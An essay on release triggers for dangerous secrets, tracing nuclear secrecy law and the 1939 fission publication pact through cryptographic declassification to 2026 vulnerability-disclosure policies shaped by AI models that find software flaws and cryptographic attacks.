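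The new law was the US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), which is still in force as amended. Section 141 bars the exchange of Restricted Data, with exceptions in section 144, and keeps the old condition in a new form. Congress no longer has to declare that safeguards exist, but an "international arrangement", meaning a treaty or an agreement that Congress has approved, has to establish them. The bar is also wider than in 1946 because it covers all Restricted Data, including weapon designs.

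Section 144, in the U.S. Code's chapter on the control of information, lets the president authorise several kinds of cooperation:

- sharing data on reactors, nuclear materials and other civilian uses;
- giving an ally or a regional defence organisation what it needs for defence plans, for training, and for judging what an enemy's atomic weapons could do;
- since 1958, exchanging weapon design data with an ally that has already made substantial progress towards its own atomic weapons, which at the time meant Britain.

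The president must first decide that the cooperation will promote American defence and security without unreasonable risk, but international control does not have to be in place. The information goes to one government, which must agree to protect it, and remains secret from everyone else. The Act's definition of an international arrangement excludes these agreements for cooperation, so no number of them can satisfy the condition in section 141.

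The exceptions probably also removed most of the pressure to meet that condition. Allies and the nuclear industry had the strongest reasons to want the information, and both could now get much of it through the exceptions. The governments still shut out were mainly rivals and countries without nuclear weapons, which had little influence in Congress. A clause that Congress wrote as a temporary bar has therefore lasted eighty years, and the president decides whether to disclose information to other nations.

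### The argument for staged release

None of this shows that the original idea was wrong. The case for releasing findings as control takes hold rests on five premises:

1. Other countries will eventually reach the same findings, so secrecy only buys time.
2. A finding is less dangerous once inspectors can detect anyone who uses it to make weapons.
3. Nobody can design or run that inspection without knowing some of the findings.
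4. The holder can divide its findings so that the less dangerous ones are needed first.
5. A government that completes one stage honestly is more likely to complete the next.

If all five are true, the holder should release enough to start talks, then release each further part once the controls that make its release tolerable are working.

The first premise held up in the nuclear case. The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they reported. The second premise is only partly true, because detection gives warning but does not stop anyone. The consultants claimed only that a nation that seized the Authority's plants would reveal its intentions and that others would have time to respond. The third premise is strong when a technology is new and weaker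 once foreign experts have learned the basics themselves.

The fourth depends on the finding. Staged release suited nuclear weapons well because a bomb took theory, materials, factories and years of practical experience, and a government could disclose the theory while withholding the rest. A finding whose whole danger lies in one short fact can't be released in stages.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A government that plans to cheat at the end has good reason to comply with the early stages if they require it to give up little. Completing a stage is good evidence of a government's intentions only if a government planning to cheat would have had to give up a lot to complete it.

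### Who moves first

Whoever discloses first cannot take the information back if the other side stops. Both opening proposals of 1946 therefore had the other side move first. Baruch wanted the Soviet survey early, and Gromyko wanted the American bombs destroyed early. In the May 1952 discussion at the State Department, Benjamin Cohen pointed out that a new aggression would release the other parties from their obligations. Nitze still saw danger in disclosing and then facing such an aggression. The United States would be free to rearm, but the aggressor would keep the information it had learned.

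Small steps give more protection than a right to withdraw. As an invented example, suppose each side's secrets are worth 100 and the two sides take turns disclosing equal instalments. Whoever goes first never risks more than one unreturned instalment. But someone must agree that each stage is complete before the next begins. The final column assumes a 90 per cent chance of agreement each time.

| Number of stages | Most that the first mover can lose | Chance that every stage gets through |
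|---|---|---|
| 3, as the French wanted | 33 | 73% |
| 5, as the United States proposed | 20 | 59% |
| 8, as the British floated | 12.5 | 43% |

Dividing a release into more stages makes each step safer but makes the whole process less likely to finish. The instalments were very unequal, because the weapons came last. The Atomic Energy Commission gave no reason for dividing the fourth stage, but doing so would have made the largest instalment smaller.

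Equal instalments are hard to design when the two sides keep different kinds of secret. In 1946 the United States had bomb technology to protect, while the Soviet Union had a closed territory whose mines and factories American bombers could not easily find. Later American plans at least made balance an explicit aim. An outline treaty of 1962, in the records of the United Nations, required that no state gain a military advantage at any stage. Modern cryptography can help with a narrower problem by locking in the content of later instalments before the first is released.

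### What counts as effective

If "effective" means that no nation could make a bomb in secret, the condition can never be met. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1952 that the two powers had accumulated so much bomb material that technical methods alone could hardly confirm a declared stock. According to ICAAD's chronology, the United States doubted in March 1955 that any foreseeable plan could completely guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. Two months later the Soviet Union also recognised that states could evade international control and make weapons secretly.

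A weaker reading creates the opposite problem, because the condition might already have been met. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades, and the Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most countries to accept those inspections. But the treaty leaves five countries with nuclear weapons, section 141 does not specify whether such safeguards are enough, and the United States has continued to apply the bar.

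The remedy is to replace the adjective with a test for each stage. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants suggested one when they wrote that the Authority might have to certify satisfactory control of raw materials before taking on certain other work. "Satisfactory" is still a judgement, but it concerns mines and ore shipments, which inspectors can count. *Freedom From War* (1961), an American disarmament programme, proposed moving from one stage to the next once states had carried out every measure in the current stage, inspectors had verified them, and the means of verifying the next stage were ready. Inspectors could use such tests to establish whether the parties had done what they agreed to do, though not to prove that cheating was impossible.

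### When the holder is the judge

Under the 1946 Act, the executive branch could not share atomic secrets until Congress declared that it could. Congress could refuse for any reason, including a wish to keep the American monopoly, and no foreign government could appeal. Baruch's sequence would have given the United States a similar power to withhold secrets, but less openly.

This arrangement has some merit. No state was likely to give up its most valuable military secrets on a foreign official's word, and a holder that keeps the final decision may be willing to promise more at the start. The consultants' alternative was to let the Authority certify progress under a charter that all parties had accepted. This takes the decision away from the holder only if no government can block the certificate, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Physics Today's *Atomic Energy and Foreign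 Policy* reported that the Soviet foreign minister appeared to accept inspection without a veto in October 1950, but no agreement followed.

A deadline would have been a more modest check. *Freedom From War* and the 1962 outline both set time limits for their stages, so a government that wanted to stall would at least have had to do so openly. The Acts of 1946 and 1954 set no deadline. Congress could have kept the final say while requiring itself to vote every ten years on whether the bar was justified.

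## Release when others already know

A technical finding can stop being secret without a treaty, an inspector or a vote in Congress if outsiders reach it through their own work (independent discovery). FAS notes that this possibility means government control of scientific information is never total. The argument for making independent discovery a release trigger is that once rivals have the finding, secrecy delays nobody and has only drawbacks.

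The argument works if every rival that matters knows the whole finding and believes it, but often some don't. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but American design data would still have helped a country without one. A rival may know one result but not the next, which it needs just as much. It may also have read the right answer among several wrong ones, and would learn a good deal if a government that had done the experiment confirmed which was right. Physicists met some of these difficulties in 1939, before the US government took much interest in their work.

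### The pact of 1939

In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power plant or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction for years. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he had suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, that it might be necessary to stop publication. He promised to cable if anyone agreed to do so.

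Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" In Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had seen the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review*, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to have the journal hold them. Then they learned that Joliot's team had just published the same discovery in *Nature*.

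Fermi thought that withholding now made no sense. Szilard disagreed because the French had shown that fission releases neutrons but not how many, and a chain reaction depends on the number. He also expected Joliot to give in if the Americans stayed silent, because they could read his results without sharing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to the French. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that there were "no harmful consequences to be feared". Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This was a poor release trigger because nobody could have said when that certainty had arrived or who would announce it. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that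 secrecy could work.

Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington group had seen only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and had since promised to cooperate. Joliot published anyway. Weart adds that the French feared losing priority and research money, and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth wrote instead that Joliot had apparently refused because of an American letter already in the *Physical Review*. Weart's version is more reliable because it draws on the cables.

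At Columbia the decision fell to George Pegram, a senior physicist, who also chose to publish. By Szilard's account, Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and took this as proof that they had spread, but Szilard himself had told the man under a pledge of secrecy. Joliot and Pegram both acted partly on bad evidence that the secret was out.

The French sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 7 April, and it appeared on the 22nd. The true figure is about 2.5. Their first paper, which Fermi thought had ended the secret, had left out the number of neutrons, the most important detail. Weart reports that the second paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was really possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

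### Publication as a threat

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In October, a US government committee under Lyman Briggs promised $6,000 for experiments and then went quiet.

In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how to start a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, and used it to press the government. He recalled proposing to publish unless officials asked him not to and were willing to act. Albert Einstein passed the message on in March, in a letter reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt*, which said the work would appear in print unless "held up". Official inaction would therefore have led to publication while the finding was still dangerous.

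The threat was weaker than it sounded. Szilard's correspondence with the journal (Tate and Mitchell, 1940) shows that by 14 February the staff had agreed to hold the manuscript until he released it. In April he told the editor, John Tate, that he did not want it printed until the government said it had no objection. Szilard still credited the paper with prompting another committee meeting, after which Briggs asked him to delay publication. It probably did not produce the $6,000, because a memorandum of 20 February, cited by Smyth, recorded the transfer more than two weeks before Einstein wrote.

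### What silence protected in 1940

That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, also asked him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and switched from carbon to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

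The German case is the best evidence against reading "others already know" loosely. German physicists had known about fission for more than a year and had government support, but they still lacked one measurement. Releasing that measurement on the grounds that they already knew about fission would have supplied what they lacked.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step on the route from uranium to plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a censorship system through the National Research Council. Editors sent him fission papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a small group of physicists, and he told the editors which ones to hold. A wider Reference Committee did the same for other military subjects. Smyth stresses that the system was purely voluntary. Breit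 expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit, but neither Weart nor Smyth mentions a date or event that would trigger publication.

### How the end of the war became a decision to publish

Tate's letters, in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), show that the wartime papers came out because he decided to print them. Japan's surrender in August 1945 did not automatically trigger their release.

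On 5 March 1946 Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication. He told Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, that they could still be stopped if Condon thought publication unwise. Condon replied three weeks later. He agreed that "further delay serves no useful purpose", but worried about the public mood over spies and suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the army's committee on declassification. Tate wrote to Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the shorter papers, that their authors favoured publication, and that he thought the official Smyth account had already indicated everything in them.

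Tolman replied on 4 April that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He thought a prudent editor would still seek advice, because a few items might need to be removed, and he recommended asking John Ruhoff, an army officer. The file contains no answer from Ruhoff. Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, including two on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted about five years earlier, in January and March 1941.

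The end of the war therefore led only indirectly to the papers' release. It allowed the government to publish its own account, and Tate could then argue that the papers revealed nothing new. He also took silence as consent to publish.

That spring, Szilard made the same argument for his 1940 paper, with less success. He read the army's secret declassification guide and concluded that nothing in the paper had to stay secret. But he also sent a copy of the paper to the army, which asked him not to publish for the time being and mentioned objections from the Patent Office. Tate was ready to print the original version in August 1946. His correspondence with Szilard ends that month with the paper still unpublished.

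### Could someone else find it?

The army sometimes released information before a rival had discovered it. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* gives the rules for what could go into the Smyth account. One test was whether competent scientists already knew a fact, or could deduce it from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded. Another was whether 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. With the second test, officials could make an estimate at once instead of waiting for a discovery they might never see.

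In March 1947, however, the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff that releases in other countries after 30 March 1946 could not justify declassifying certain topics.

### The present American rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials deciding whether to classify or declassify nuclear information must consider whether it is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that secrecy would damage the credibility of the classification system. This is one of seven criteria, so officials can find that information is widely known and still keep it secret. A leak does not declassify nuclear information or other secrets. Under the Code's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, a sufficiently authoritative or credible leak of nuclear information only obliges an official to consider declassification,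 and the regulation sets no deadline.

Both provisions can be reasonable, because one concerns what the world knows and the other who may act on it. If a leak ended secrecy automatically, anyone with access could declassify a weapon design by giving it to a newspaper. The leaked version might also be incomplete, wrong or little read.

The remaining reason is that official confirmation adds information. Suppose ten designs are in print, only one works, and a rival can test one a year. On average, the rival needs five and a half years to reach the right one. If officials confirm that design by declassifying it, the rival can test it first and save four and a half years, even though the design was already public.

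The bombing of Hiroshima was the largest confirmation of this kind. *Declassifying Classified Information*, another chapter of Quist's treatise, counts it as the first major declassification of atomic information because it showed that a fission weapon would work.

The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming or expanding on what they read in the open literature. They must keep quiet about anything they suspect is secret. If officials denied false reports but refused to discuss true ones, readers could tell which reports were true.

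A drawback of this policy is that officials can keep protecting a fact that any specialist could look up, and American courts have largely let them. Quist cites one ruling that information remains classified until the government officially discloses it. The case for secrecy is weakest when outsiders have published a result that anyone can check, such as a mathematical proof. It is stronger for a bomb design that nobody outside government can test, since outsiders would need official confirmation to know whether it works.

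### Magnetic fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, and one way to control it is to hold very hot gas in a magnetic field. The United States began secret research on this method in 1951. In 1955, the public could know only that the programme existed and where the work took place, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002).

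In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. American officials now knew that a capable rival was working on the problem and was willing to talk about it, but they still moved gradually. Atomic Energy Commission minutes held by ICAAD show that the commission voted to approach Britain about a joint guide to what should stay secret, with only its chairman, Lewis Strauss, opposed. The two governments approved the guide in January 1958. On 30 August 1958 Strauss and Britain's John Cockcroft announced in Geneva that both countries had declassified their programmes, according to a press report of the time, *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*.

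Full release came roughly seven years after the American work began and 28 months after Kurchatov spoke. It was probably easier than releasing bomb data because nobody had a working fusion reactor whose design the release could confirm. Magnetic fusion is still on the list of subjects that American officials presume to be unclassified.

### Two cryptographic methods

Cryptographers have waited longer for their secret work to be acknowledged. In public-key cryptography, a person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them, so two strangers can exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the idea in 1976 without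 knowing of the British work. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ acknowledged its own discoveries in December 1997.

In an internal history that GCHQ released at that time, Ellis wrote that agencies normally allow such disclosures only after showing that secrecy can bring no further benefit. That standard is much stricter than asking whether others already know. By 1978 anyone could read the method in a journal, but how early GCHQ had found it was still secret, and revealing that might have given rivals a hint of how far ahead GCHQ was in other areas.

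The second method, differential cryptanalysis, is a way of breaking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the differences pass through the cipher. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and built the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted, to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency, they kept their reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM gave the company's account in 1994. By then IBM had something to gain from explaining the design, since critics had long suspected that the unexplained parts concealed a weakness.

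| Finding | Holder had it | Outsiders disclosed it | Holder released or acknowledged it | Total delay | Delay after outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission | March 1939 | March 1939 | April 1939 | Six weeks | One month |
| Magnetic fusion research | 1951 | April 1956 | August 1958 | About 7 years | 28 months |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | December 1997 | 27 years | 21 years |
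| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 20 years | 4 years |

### What a holder can see

GCHQ's mathematicians could read the American papers as soon as they came out, so the 21-year delay after 1976 was not caused by difficulty detecting the event. No rule required the agency to respond to the papers. A trigger tied to publication would have created that requirement, and outsiders could have checked the publication date themselves.

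It is harder to tell whether others know about a finding before anyone publishes it. Between 1970 and 1976, nothing in the open literature showed that anyone had discovered public-key cryptography, although GCHQ had. If another agency had discovered it too, GCHQ would not have learned this from a journal. A trigger tied to publication will therefore often fire late, after the rivals who matter most have made the discovery in secret.

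A government may learn from spies that a rival has secretly matched one of its classified findings. If the government declassifies the finding soon after the rival matches it, the rival may guess that someone has been reading its files, so the government has a reason to keep the finding secret to protect the spy.

A publication trigger also needs precise wording. The trigger "when others know about fission" would have been met in January 1939. A narrower one, "when someone outside the project publishes a correct value for carbon's absorption of neutrons," would have remained unmet through 1940, and a physicist could have checked its status. But publishing that wording would have revealed which measurement mattered.

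## Release when a defence is available

The case for waiting until a defence is available is that a finding about a weakness is dangerous while the weakness is open. Once someone has closed it, an attacker gains little from the details, while engineers or doctors can use them to check the remedy and look for similar weaknesses. The holder of the finding should therefore publish after the remedy arrives. The holder can often influence this trigger by helping to create the defence, whereas a government cannot decide when a rival will make a discovery.

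This trigger works if a remedy is possible, someone is working on it, it reaches the people at risk, and it does not reveal the finding. Software researchers have used the trigger for years, but in 2026 AI models that find flaws in large numbers put it under severe strain.

### Patches and deadlines

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a computer. Researchers who find one usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

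1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, which may be a company or a few volunteers.
2. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, and releases it to users.
3. The researcher publishes the technical details, often a few weeks later.
4. If the maker has released no patch by a deadline, the researcher publishes anyway.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, set the best-known terms. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, the software's maker had 90 days to release a patch. Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77. If day 90 arrived without a patch, Project Zero published at once, unless the maker could deliver one within another 14 days. The maker had only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. Google justifies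 the shorter deadline by noting that attackers compromise more devices every day. Seven days is long enough to warn users and tell them how to disable or restrict the affected service, though it may be too short to write a patch.

The flaw was published once a patch was available, or on day 90 if there was still no patch. Without the deadline, a maker could have prevented publication by never writing a patch, and its users would have stayed exposed without knowing it. If every flaw had instead been published on day 90, one fixed in the first week would have stayed secret for almost three more months, and one fixed on day 89 would have become public the next day, before most users had installed the patch.

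The deadline seems to have made some companies work faster. Project Zero (2019) reported that one maker responded 40 per cent faster over seven years of reports about the same product, and that another issued security updates twice as often. These are the team's own figures for two makers it chose. By 2020, according to Security Magazine, makers were fixing 97.7 per cent of reported flaws within 90 days, so the deadline worked mainly as a threat. Project Zero extended it in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension, to 216 days, covered Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors.

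Unlike an agency with a classified secret, a researcher who knows of a software flaw usually wants to publish it. The software's maker may want a delay but can't impose one.

### Why Project Zero dropped the trigger

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its trigger with a fixed deadline. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The seven-day deadline for flaws under attack remains, and the team may publish sooner if the maker asks or if others have made the details public.

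Silvanovich gave two main reasons. First, attackers can use AI models to compare the old and new versions of a program and find the flaw almost as soon as the patch appears, so the 30-day wait no longer protects users. Second, with a set date, the team does not have to decide whether a flaw has been fixed. That was difficult, especially for code that a company runs on its own machines, where outsiders cannot look, and the team often had to contact the maker several times about one report. It no longer has time for this because AI tools now find several flaws a week in products where the team once found a few a year.

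Three days later Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, kept the patch as a trigger but shortened its backstop deadline. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. If a patch arrives, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. The table shows when the details of a serious flaw would normally be published under each policy, counting from the report and ignoring extensions.

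| Policy | Patched on day 20 | Never patched | Under attack and unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 7 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 7 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 7 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 | Day 7 |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change in timelines to independent discovery. When one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and the company is seeing this happen more often.

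Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2 per cent chance of finding a given flaw in any 30 days. Over 90 days their chance is about 6 per cent, which a maker might accept in return for a careful repair. If AI tools raise the 30-day chance to 20 per cent, the 90-day chance rises to 49 per cent. A 30-day deadline would reduce it to 20 per cent, but only if the maker meets the deadline. If the maker still needs 60 days, attackers would have a 36 per cent chance of finding the flaw before the repair under a 90-day deadline. A 30-day deadline would instead make the flaw public a month before users could get the repair.

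Shorter deadlines therefore help only if they speed up repairs, and critics doubt they can keep doing so indefinitely. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". The same article reported 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total.

### PHP and the difference between available and installed

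PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. In August 2026 researchers at two security firms, Calif and Wiz, found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a server.

A PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws two years earlier. As Constantin reported in *A structural failure* (2026), nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time, and the security team could not agree on a repair. One proposed fix would have broken existing programs, and another would have required changes to thousands of extensions. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure". Because a PHP developer had found the flaw, the team faced no deadline from an outside researcher.

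The foundation planned to release patches on 22 October. On the 20th the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online, without technical details. A consultant who had posted the numbers apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Later on the 20th Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation moved the release forward by only one day, to the 21st, because the distributors who supply PHP to most users were still preparing their versions.

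Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reported that the PHP team had reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began. Chainguard, a supplier that had received the patch in advance, made that decision itself and shipped the patched software more than six hours early, with its chief executive citing reports of attacks. Barnes, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), replied that the reports did not hold up. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the foundation objected that attackers could analyse the patched files before other users had the patch.

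Amazon's evidence partly supports Chainguard. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and several more early on the 21st, before Chainguard acted. But Amazon could not tell whether the attempts would have worked on real systems. Well-informed people disagreed that day about whether attacks had begun, even though this looks like a plain factual condition.

The patch itself then set off far more attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes figures from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. This fits Project Zero's view that a patch now reveals the flaw at once. About three weeks later, though, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers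 some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was much harder on a live website than in a demonstration.

Many users could not install the official patch. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. Some suppliers adapted the patch for old versions, and some organisations took their websites offline.

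Waiting until most users had installed the PHP patch before publishing the details would mainly have kept those details from defenders, because attackers would have been studying the patch in the meantime. The publication date would also have depended on the owners of the most neglected websites. Waiting for installation makes more sense when people can adopt the remedy without learning what it protects against.

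### The flaws that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. More than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues withheld the details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so that readers could later check that nobody had altered the text. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

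Anthropic (2026) also gave a group of companies and organisations early access to the model so that they could repair important software first. It later let these partners share findings outside the group, as The Next Web reported in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The arrangement let some defenders prepare before the public knew the details, although it favoured those Anthropic had chosen.

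Makers did not repair flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to makers by 2 November, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. Comparing this with Project Zero's 97.7 per cent is unfair to the makers, because many of the reports were recent, but it still shows the difficulty with a backstop. Threatening to publish carries little risk when makers fix nearly everything in time. If they fix only a small share, the researcher has to publish many open flaws or break its own rule.

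In mid-2026 the security firm VulnCheck found ten flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and expected another 168 to reach it within a month. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines in November, it acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's makers another 30 days. The extension may well have been safer for users, but makers that have seen one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to believe the next will be enforced.

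The deadline also starts only when the maker receives a report. By November, external firms had confirmed 6,009 of the models' findings as real, but only 1,862 had reached makers through that review. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also holds confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Those flaws have no deadline yet, and no maker is working on a patch for them. A backstop deadline counted from the day of discovery would close this gap, but it would also penalize researchers for checking their work carefully.

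### A toxin without an antitoxin

Biologists face the same choice, but their remedies take longer to develop. In October 2013 two public health researchers in California, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Existing antitoxins had failed against it in their tests. They published their papers but kept the toxin's genetic sequence out of the public database until an antitoxin was available.

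The toxin's sequence was withheld for the same reason as the details of an unpatched software flaw, but the objections were stronger. Other scientists would normally have used the sequence to check the claim that no antitoxin worked, which was the whole reason for secrecy. Scientists may also need the withheld information to develop an antitoxin, in which case secrecy delays the defence that should allow publication. A software maker always receives the details of a flaw, but a new toxin has no maker to notify, so the holder has to identify the laboratories that could build or test a defence and share the finding with them privately.

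*Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that a later study found existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, though much less efficiently than they neutralise the familiar types. At least a partial defence therefore already existed when the researchers decided to wait for one. Their caution was reasonable given their first results, since many people could have died if they had published and no antitoxin worked. But a holder that waits for a remedy should first let someone else test the existing ones. It should also say how well a remedy has to work to count as available, because an antitoxin may work only in much larger amounts.

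### Two kinds of cryptographic finding

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One described a new quantum attack on mathematical problems underlying two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company had shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government earlier that month, on 16 November according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

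A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its assessment the same day. Its main finding, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, was that at the sizes the standards use, the new method needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. Panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

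Nothing had to be repaired before publication, so the useful condition for release was that independent experts had checked the finding and seen no danger to systems in use. Anthropic had published two other cryptographic attacks in July after reaching the same conclusion about them.

Even this short period of secrecy did some harm. Word of the lattice work spread among researchers after a workshop in mid-November, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) described days of speculation that modern cryptography was about to fail. In The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why outsiders like him had to reassure the public. Knodel, in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026), put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. A brief statement that no system in use was at risk would probably have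 calmed most people without revealing the mathematics.

The other finding is still secret. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that leading AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Gongora's *Digital security* describes a joint warning in which eight large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption as soon as possible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and "valid" discovery but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Both governments said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the discoveries affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods.

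In this case a defence is available, because organisations can already switch to the post-quantum standards, but installing it will take years. Britain wants its highest-priority services to switch by 2031 and everyone to finish by 2035, and American agencies have similar deadlines. The holders could publish now if the release trigger is an available defence, but they might wait nine years if the defence must be installed first.

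The case for waiting is stronger here than it was for PHP, because attackers can find the PHP flaw by studying its patch, while ML-KEM reveals nothing about a new way to break RSA. The switch was also under way before the discoveries, so it reveals little about them. The main argument against a nine-year wait is independent discovery, since more than one AI company has apparently found something and others with similar models may follow. A backstop well before 2035 would therefore be sensible, and it could require the holders to justify further secrecy instead of forcing them to publish.

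New encryption also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied and can decrypt once it learns the method. The risk to the owners of those messages fades only as the contents lose their value. A trigger that waits for a complete defence would therefore never allow the release of a finding of this kind.

### Asking for a remedy to an unknown flaw

Secrecy also weakens the pressure for a remedy. Customers cannot demand a patch, and legislators cannot fund one, if they have never heard of the problem. For example, PHP's small and underfunded team struggled with a flaw for two years while the companies that depended on PHP knew nothing about it.

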